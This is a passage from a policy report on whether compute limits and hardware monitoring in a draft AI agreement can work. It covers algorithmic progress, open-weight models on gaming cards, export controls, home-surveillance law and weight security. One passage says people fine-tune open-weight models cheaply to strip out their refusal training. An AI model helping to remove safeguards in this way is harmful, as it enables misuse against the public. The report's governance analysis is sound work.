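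The factors of 16 and 60 come from comparing the scores of models released between 2023 and 2025 on a set of standard tests. The calculation takes the smallest amount of training compute that any model had needed to reach each score, and measures how fast that amount fell. The median across scores is a 16-fold fall per year, and a weighted average is nearly 60-fold. The factor of 6 in the table is a middle case.

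The higher factors are unreliable. For individual scores, the yearly fall ranged from a factor of about 2 to about 30,000, which suggests that a few unusual models strongly affected the results. Newer models may also score well partly because their developers prepared them for the tests or because the questions appeared in the training data. Reasoning models also complicate the comparison because they use more compute for each answer, while the calculation counts only training compute.

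Ho and colleagues tried to isolate improvements in training, whereas the test scores show how quickly later developers match a result somebody has already achieved. Matching a result is easier than achieving it first, partly because developers can use a large finished model to produce training data for a small one. A ban on large training runs might slow later developers down, because there would be no new large models to learn from. But developers had already trained between 50 and 100 models with more than 10²⁴ FLOP by mid-2025, and anyone can download many of them.

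Even the lowest factor is a serious problem for the draft agreement. With a factor of 3 a year, the 16-chip limit would have to fall to about 5 chips after one year and fewer than 2 after two years to give the same protection. With a factor of 16 a year, it would have to fall to a single chip after one year. Cheaper hardware makes this worse, because the computing power a given sum buys grows about 1.3-fold a year.

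Progress can also come in jumps. Scher and colleagues cite an estimate that the transformer, the design behind today's language models, cut the compute needed to about a seventh on its own, equal to nearly two years of progress at the average rate. Inspectors could plan for a steady decline, but a discovery like this might make their limit obsolete before they knew about it.

Scher and colleagues therefore want to ban research that makes AI training more efficient. They think the ban is enforceable because probably only thousands or tens of thousands of people have the necessary skills, and governments could interview them and encourage whistleblowers. If the ban worked, the rates in the table would overstate the problem. But a chip register can't help to enforce it, and researchers can write a better training method on paper. The 16-chip limit therefore depends on a research ban that is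 probably harder to verify than the chip controls.

### Why large clusters still matter

Owners of large clusters benefit from the same discoveries. Suppose one company has 100,000 chips, another has 10,000, and the compute needed for each capability falls by two-thirds each year. After two years, the smaller company can do what would have taken 90,000 chips at the start, which is nearly what the larger company could do at that time. But the larger company can now do what would have taken 900,000 chips, so it is still ten times ahead.

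Scher and Thiergart call this the performance effect. It means an authority can find out where the most capable systems are being made by watching the largest clusters, even while small clusters become more useful. The effect depends on discoveries spreading widely. If a small developer kept a major improvement secret, it could overtake competitors with many more chips, and an authority that watched only the largest clusters would miss that developer.

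An authority's aim therefore determines how small a cluster it has to watch. If it wants to apply safety rules to the most advanced models, it can concentrate on the largest sites and may be able to raise its threshold as those sites grow. If it wants to stop everyone from reaching a particular capability, it has to lower the threshold every year. In the example, the smaller company almost reaches the larger one's original capability within two years. Missing this would not be important for the first aim, but it could mean that an authority with the second aim had failed completely.

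Scher and Thiergart can imagine circumstances in which inspectors would need to watch only the world's 50 largest data centres, but they think monitoring will more likely have to cover much more hardware over time. If algorithmic progress continued for long enough, ordinary consumer computers could train models that the draft agreement is meant to prevent. Scher and colleagues doubt that governments could monitor those computers and think it would be wrong to try.

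## What can be caught when capable models run on consumer machines?

Consumer computers cannot yet train the kind of model that the draft agreement is meant to prevent, but they can already run capable ones. Anyone can download the trained parameters of an open-weight model, and many of these models run at home on a consumer GPU (a graphics card sold mainly for games), so their users don't need to buy or rent an AI chip.

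### Why a finished model needs so little

Generating text takes about 2 FLOP per parameter for each token, compared with 6 in training. Training a model with 32 billion parameters on 10 trillion tokens takes about 1.9 × 10²⁴ FLOP, nearly twice the draft agreement's limit. A 1,000-token answer from that model takes about 6 × 10¹³ FLOP, so the compute used to train it could generate about 30 billion such answers.

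At home, memory is usually a tighter limit than speed, because the card should hold all the parameters at once:

memory for parameters in bytes = number of parameters × bits per parameter ÷ 8

Storing 32 billion parameters at the common 16 bits each takes 64 GB of memory, which fits on an H100 but not on a gaming card. Users therefore round each parameter to 4 bits, which loses some accuracy but reduces the total to 16 GB. Nvidia's RTX 5090 gaming card has 32 GB and cost under $2,500 in 2025, according to Epoch AI.

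The card's memory must also hold the text the model is working on. Epoch AI allows slightly more than 4 bits per parameter, about 7 GB for a text of 8,000 tokens, and 2 GB for other software. A 32-billion-parameter model therefore needs about 26 GB, which fits on the RTX 5090 but not on the older RTX 4090, which has 24 GB. By the same method, the largest model that fits has about 40 billion parameters on the RTX 5090 and 27 billion on the RTX 4090. Models that reason at length need more memory. At 20,000 tokens, the 32-billion-parameter model would fit on the RTX 5090 only if its user also compressed the working text.

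The largest open-weight models are far too big for one card. DeepSeek V4 Pro has 1.7 trillion parameters (Willison, 2026, *Qwen 3.8 27B scores 52 on the Artificial Analysis Intelligence Index*). At 4 bits each, the parameters take up 850 GB, which requires the memory of 27 RTX 5090s or 11 H100s. The draft agreement's limit is 16 H100s, so a small office could run even this model outside a monitored facility.

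### How far home models trail the best ones

In 2025, Epoch AI found that the best models that run on a single gaming card trailed the best models overall by 6 to 12 months. It considered models of up to 28 billion parameters for the RTX 4090 and up to 40 billion for the RTX 5090. For each of four measures, it fitted separate trend lines to the best small models and the best models overall, then calculated the gap between them in months.

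| Measure | What it tests | Average lag |
|---|---|---|
| GPQA-Diamond | Difficult science questions | 7.4 months |
| MMLU-Pro | A harder version of the MMLU exam | 7.3 months |
| LM Arena | Which of two models' answers people prefer | 12.4 months |
| Artificial Analysis Intelligence Index | A combined score that includes the two exams above | 6.3 months |

OpenAI's o1 scored 75% on GPQA-Diamond in December 2024. Seven months later, a 32-billion-parameter model from the South Korean company LG scored 74%.

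One of the four measures includes two of the others, so they are not independent. Epoch AI also warns that developers are more likely to tune small models to particular tests, so the lag in real use may be somewhat longer. The table's longest lag is for people's preferences, which fits that warning, although voters can also favour a pleasant style over a correct answer.

Home models have kept up since then. Artificial Analysis' *Sub-32B open weights models now offer GPT-5 level intelligence* (2026), from the company that publishes the index, reported in April that Alibaba's Qwen3.5 27B had matched GPT-5 at its medium setting, eight months after GPT-5's release. The smaller model did better than GPT-5 on tasks that require many steps of tool use, but much worse on a factual test that penalises wrong answers, scoring −42 to GPT-5's −10. Artificial Analysis links this weakness to size, because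 a model with fewer parameters can store fewer facts. The combined score partly hides the weakness. The factual test made up only 12% of the June version of the index (Artificial Analysis, 2026).

Alibaba's Qwen3.8 27B, released in August 2026, scored 52 on the index. Willison noted that this was one point below GLM-5.2, an open-weight model with 753 billion parameters. The best closed model that summer, Anthropic's Claude Opus 5, scored 61, according to The Decoder's *Anthropic's Claude Opus 5 costs well below Fable 5*. In June, yaroslavvb's *How far behind is open-source AI?* had matched GLM-5.2 with GPT-5.4, a closed model released 3.4 months earlier. That comparison puts Qwen3.8 27B very roughly five or six months behind the frontier, at the short end of Epoch AI's earlier range.

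By late November, two models from different Chinese developers shared the lead among small open-weight models in Artificial Analysis' *Comparisons of Small Open Source AI Models (4B-40B)*. On a newer scale, Qwen3.8 27B scored 303 and Nanbeige4.3-33B scored 306. By Epoch AI's arithmetic, both would fit on an RTX 5090. A model with only 7 billion parameters scored 263, about the same as Meta's 30-billion-parameter Muse Glimmer. At 4 bits each, the smaller model's parameters take less than 4 GB, so it could run on ordinary gaming cards.

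Artificial Analysis has also made its main index harder, which lowered Qwen3.8 27B's score from 52 to 20. The new score is still above the median of 11 for similar models, according to Artificial Analysis' *Qwen3.8 27B*. The best models have also improved. By mid-November, Anthropic's Fable 5.2 and OpenAI's GPT-6.2 Astra led Epoch AI's capability index, but neither met Epoch AI's standard for an employee when Epoch AI tried them on real work, according to its *Our latest work*. A small model that matches last spring's best test scores may therefore still fail at many practical jobs.

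Laptops can run these models too. *Two Years of Local AI on a Laptop* compares the best open-weight models that run on a MacBook Pro with 128 GB of memory. The top score on an earlier version of the index rose from 10 in May 2024 to at least 46 in May 2026, on the same hardware.

### What harm could a small model do?

*Small models, big threats* (Puri, 2026) examines the misuse of models with fewer than 30 billion parameters. Puri, who works at the American research organisation RAND, argues for more attention to small models.

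Puri first collected test results for more than 5,000 open-weight models from a public leaderboard. The model size needed to average 35% on six tests fell about tenfold in a year. This trend concerns moderate scores, as the best model on the leaderboard scored only 52%. Puri also acknowledges that some developers may have tuned their models to the tests.

Puri then estimated how much computing several kinds of abuse would take, including disinformation, targeted phishing emails, voice-cloning fraud and fake sexual images used for extortion. He based each estimate on a real case, such as the roughly 50,000 to 100,000 automated posts about the Brexit referendum. He divided each campaign into pieces of text, images and audio, measured the computing needed to generate each piece on an Nvidia V100, and varied the assumptions many times to get a range.

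Most of the estimated ranges fell largely within what one V100 or one Apple M2 Ultra could do. The V100 is an old data-centre chip, and the M2 Ultra is sold in ordinary desktop computers. Neither was under American export controls. Ten V100s would exceed the highest estimate for every campaign, and Puri found they cost only thousands of dollars on eBay.

The study gives good evidence that a shortage of chips would not stop these campaigns, but much weaker evidence that they would succeed, because Puri measured the computing needed to produce the material and did not test whether small models could carry out a campaign. For this he cites other experiments. In one, models with as few as 7 billion parameters were more politically persuasive than a human control group. In others, people recognised fake faces or voices only about 60% of the time. But a fraudster also needs victims' contact details,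 accounts that platforms don't block and a way to receive the money.

If a government lowered its limit on computing power enough to stop the harmful campaigns, it would also stop many ordinary uses. Puri estimated the computing needs of five such uses, including protein research, call-centre transcription and spam detection, and each needed more than any of the harmful campaigns. Puri recommends testing models' abilities, improving defences and controlling other things that an attacker needs.

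### Gaming cards in place of AI chips

Consumer cards could also weaken export controls if someone gathered enough of them to train large models. IAPS's *Are Consumer GPUs a Problem for US Export Controls?* found that Chinese organisations were probably already using American gaming cards for small and moderate AI work. News reports described workshops that added memory to the cards or rebuilt them to fit in servers.

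IAPS estimated from simulations that a well-funded Chinese buyer could collect hundreds of thousands or even millions of gaming cards by 2035, and that better enforcement could cut the number to about a third. High-end gaming cards cost less than a tenth as much as data-centre chips and had three to six times more theoretical performance per dollar. But IAPS expected data-centre chips to be about three times faster at training large models in 2025 and five times faster in 2035. Buyers of gaming cards would also have to solve problems with software, cooling and warranties.

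By this estimate, the stockpile could quickly reproduce GPT-4 but couldn't keep up with the frontier. It would probably provide at most a fifth as much compute as China's own chip production. IAPS therefore thought the incentive to collect gaming cards would depend on whether Chinese buyers had better options. They have since had several, including smuggled and rented Nvidia chips. A million RTX 4090s would equal roughly 330,000 H100s in peak speed, half of what Epoch AI thinks smugglers had brought into China by the end of 2025.

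American export rules treat gaming cards more leniently than AI chips. Under the rules of October 2023, a chip that is not "designed or marketed for use in data centers" needs no special licence if its total processing performance is below 4,800. The RTX 4090 scores about 5,300 (an H100 scores about 15,800), so exporting it to China requires a licence. However, the exporter can use an exception if it notifies BIS first and BIS doesn't object. Nvidia responded by making a slightly slower version for China that was below the limit. The rules of November 2026 concern chips in data centres and don't address someone who buys one card for a home computer.

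IAPS recommended keeping the distinction between data-centre and consumer chips for now, because chip designers can get around most technical definitions. It wanted BIS to refuse the exception for cards that are especially suitable for large AI work. This would help limit stockpiling, but buyers could still run a downloaded model on a card that BIS allows.

Gaming cards also count towards the draft agreement's limit of sixteen H100s, which is equivalent to about 48 RTX 4090s. Someone with 500 of these cards in a warehouse would break the rule, but a single card is far below the limit.

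### What sales, shipments and electricity would show

Sales records can more easily identify someone who owns 500 cards than someone who runs a harmful model on one. The market-research firm Jon Peddie Research counted about 35 million desktop graphics cards shipped in 2024 and about 12 million in the third quarter of 2025. Many of these have too little memory for the best small models, but the figures leave out laptops and Apple computers that can run them. Epoch AI estimates that all AI chips sold by the end of 2025 amount to only 20 million H100-equivalents.

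A register of consumer cards would need tens of millions of new entries a year, mostly for gamers, and would have to track second-hand sales between individuals. Even a perfect register would show only that someone owned a suitable card. Requiring shops and distributors to report bulk purchases would be more sensible, because it would help authorities find stockpiles and unregistered clusters.

Shipping records show even less. Retailers send cards in ordinary parcels and inside finished computers, and the model is downloaded separately. A 16 GB model file takes about 20 minutes to download over a 100-megabit home connection, and the user can then copy it to a memory stick. The host website may have a record of the download, but not of any later copies. Location checks on consumer cards would add little, because the authority wouldn't care which city a gaming computer was in.

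Nobody can tell a model from a game by its electricity use either. An RTX 5090 is rated for up to 575 watts, so four hours of a demanding game or of heavy AI use could each take about 2.3 kilowatt-hours, less than a tenth of what an average American home uses in a day. If the card ran at full power day and night, it would use about half as much as the home. That would show up on the bill, but so would an electric heater, and a typical home charger for an electric car draws as much power as a dozen of these cards.

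The methods that recognise AI work from its power use need a probe on the chip or at least two readings a second, while many household smart meters record one total every 15 minutes. Even if a meter could reliably detect inference, the users would mostly be doing homework, writing code or chatting. To find misuse, the authority would need to know what users had asked the model.

### What monitoring homes would require

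An authority that wanted this information would have to put monitoring software on private computers or read people's conversations with their models. Owners could remove the software or disconnect the computer from the internet. The law is also a serious obstacle, at least in the United States.

Kyllo v. United States (2001) concerned federal agents who pointed a thermal camera at a man's home in Oregon because they suspected he was growing cannabis under lamps. The image showed that part of the roof and one wall were unusually warm. The Supreme Court ruled by five votes to four that using a device not in general public use to learn details of the inside of a home is a search, which normally requires a warrant. After that ruling, the government could hardly scan whole neighbourhoods for warm computers. Industrial sites have less protection. In 1986, the court allowed environmental officials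 to photograph a chemical plant from the air without a warrant.

Courts have given electricity records less protection than the inside of a home. In 2012, a federal appeals court made an Alaskan utility hand over certain customers' records to drug investigators without a warrant, partly because the records belonged to the company. But the Supreme Court weakened the reasoning behind such rulings in 2018, when it decided in Carpenter v. United States that police generally need a warrant for a person's phone-location history, even though a phone company holds it.

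Two months after Carpenter, an appeals court held that Naperville, Illinois, was conducting a search when it collected smart meter readings every 15 minutes, because the data could reveal what people did at home. The court allowed the collection because the city was using the data to run the electricity grid, not to prosecute anyone. It warned that it might decide differently if the city took readings more often or made the data easier for police to get. Detecting AI use this way would require both changes.

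In a more recent case, Sacramento's public utility searched records by postcode for homes with high electricity use, much as an AI authority might want to, and passed tens of thousands of tips to police looking for cannabis. In November 2025, a California judge ruled that this violated a state privacy law.

These rulings still allow police to investigate a particular suspect. If an informant reports that someone is using a model to plan an attack, police can apply for a warrant to seize the computer. The rulings make it much harder to find that suspect by monitoring everyone, though the Supreme Court has not yet ruled on smart meters. Other countries have different laws, but a government willing to monitor every home would still have to pick out the dangerous users from millions of harmless ones.

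### Which uses still need a lot of hardware

How much of this matters depends on what somebody wants to do with AI. The table gives rough requirements with current methods.

| Activity | Hardware | Records it leaves |
|---|---|---|
| Training a frontier model | Tens of thousands of AI chips or more | Chip sales, building permits, power demand, satellite images |
| Training a good small model from the start | About 1,000 H100s for five or six weeks | Chip sales; power demand that is easy to overlook |
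| Modifying an open-weight model | One gaming card for a few hours | Almost none |
| Running one copy | One gaming card or a good laptop | Almost none |
| Running thousands of copies at once | Perhaps 100 AI chips, or thousands of home computers | Bulk purchases or cloud accounts; sometimes power demand |

Hardware records still reveal training better than any other activity, even for small models. The second row assumes 27 billion parameters, 10 trillion tokens and chips that run at half their peak 16-bit speed. Training that model takes 1.6 × 10²⁴ FLOP, which is above the draft agreement's limit, and the company in Ohio could finish in about eight days with its 5,000 chips. Epoch AI's *Keeping up with the GPTs* (2026) describes many open-model developers as short of compute, but only by comparison with companies like OpenAI. They still need clusters that an authority could find. Algorithmic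 progress and pooled training will make such training harder to detect over time.

Modifying a finished model takes much less computation. Training a 27-billion-parameter model on another 10 million tokens takes about 1.6 × 10¹⁸ FLOP. The draft agreement caps further training at 10²³ FLOP, more than 60,000 times as much. Memory would be a problem if the user had to adjust every parameter, but a common method leaves the compressed model unchanged and trains a small set of added parameters. Companies use such methods to teach a model their own vocabulary. People also use them to remove a model's training to refuse harmful requests, so safeguards inside an open-weight model are easy to undo.

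Running thousands of copies takes more hardware, but fewer AI chips than copies, because a chip can read the parameters from its memory once and use them for many conversations at the same time. If each chip handled 50 conversations, 5,000 conversations would need 100 chips. Such a cluster would draw 170 to 200 kilowatts and look like an ordinary business to the electricity company. A register of AI chips or a cloud provider that knew its customers might reveal it.

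Puri's estimates suggest that much online fraud would stay below even this size. He accepts that limits on compute can still restrict harms that grow with the number of chips, such as mass surveillance or large groups of automated drones. A police force that wanted to analyse every camera in a country would need far more than a gaming card. Hardware records remain useful for these harms, even though anyone can run one copy of a model.

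Renting will also matter more as prices fall. *The Price of Progress* (2025) estimates that the cost of reaching a given test score falls by a factor of 5 to 10 each year. A person without a suitable graphics card can therefore rent enough computing power very cheaply, although the provider can cut off customers it catches misusing a model.

### Keeping the weights inside

Centralising AI chips would not catch home use, for the same reason that tracking them does not. Even if every AI chip in the world were in an inspected building, people could still run models they had already downloaded on home computers. Inspectors could only prevent additional capable models from reaching those computers, and they would need to control the weights (the file of trained parameters) as well as the chips.

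A facility could make model weights harder to steal by limiting how much data leaves it, since customers need only the text of their answers. A limit of one megabyte per second would allow about 250,000 tokens a second. A thief who used the whole connection would need about ten days to steal the 850 GB of DeepSeek V4 Pro at 4 bits, but less than four hours to steal a 27-billion-parameter model. The limit protects large models much better than small ones. It gives no protection against an employee who carries out a drive, so guards would also have to search people and equipment.

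Weights also reach consumer machines more often through publication than through theft. Alibaba, Meta and Google publish weights because open models attract users and developers, and researchers can study them closely. A rule that confined weights to declared facilities would have to ban publication for models above some level of capability. People would lose models that work offline and keep their data private, and a few companies would gain more control over who can use AI.

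One country couldn't do much by itself to limit access to these models. The leading small models in November came from China, and others near the top came from the United States and the United Arab Emirates. Epoch AI calculates that the best open-weight models of any size have trailed the best closed ones by four months on average since January 2026. If the US government banned American companies from publishing weights, people could still download models from Chinese companies.

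Even perfect control of a large model's weights would not contain all of its abilities, because developers can still train small models on its answers. Epoch AI lists this technique, called distillation, among the reasons that home models improve so quickly. Large-scale distillation still requires a training cluster, which inspectors could look for, and the company selling the answers can watch for customers who seem to be collecting training data. Inspected facilities are therefore most useful against home use if they control both the publication of weights and the training of new small models, though neither measure would recall models that people already have.

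### How much time does oversight buy?

The lag Epoch AI reports between frontier models and those that run on consumer machines suggests that monitoring large data centres can give governments early warning. A new capability usually appears first in a big data centre whose owner is easy to identify. A government that learns of the capability at once may have 6 to 12 months before someone can run a comparable model at home. In *Top 10 Data Insights and Gradient Updates of 2025* (2025), Epoch AI expects frontier capabilities to become "widely available and unrestricted in less than a year".

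That period could be valuable for cybersecurity. If a frontier model can find serious flaws in common software, its developer can use it to find and report them before a home model can. But companies often take months to install updates, and some old equipment never gets any. Defences against fraud and fake voices would also need time to spread, and Puri's estimates suggest that the computing needed for both is already widely available.

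The evidence for this period comes from general tests, so the lag for a particular danger could be longer or shorter. Small models have poor factual knowledge, which suggests a longer lag for tasks that depend on remembering specialised facts, although a model connected to the internet can look many of them up. The lag could be shorter if someone trained a small model for one harmful purpose. It is also hard to measure because companies keep some models for internal use, so outsiders don't know when a capability first appeared.

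For an attack that needs only one copy, the lag delays the problem but does not reduce it. Puri gives the example of an attacker who uses AI to design a deadly pathogen, which might take very little computing. His study did not test this, and no result described here shows that a current home model could guide someone through designing one. The argument assumes that running a model takes little hardware, which is well established, and that small models will gain the dangerous ability, which is much less certain.

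If they do gain it, six months would probably be too short to prepare biological defences, because developing, testing and distributing a vaccine usually takes longer. Puri notes that defenders could lose even with far more computing power. But an attacker would also need materials and a laboratory to make the pathogen. Puri suggests stronger safeguards around both, which would also work against someone whose computer never appears in any record.
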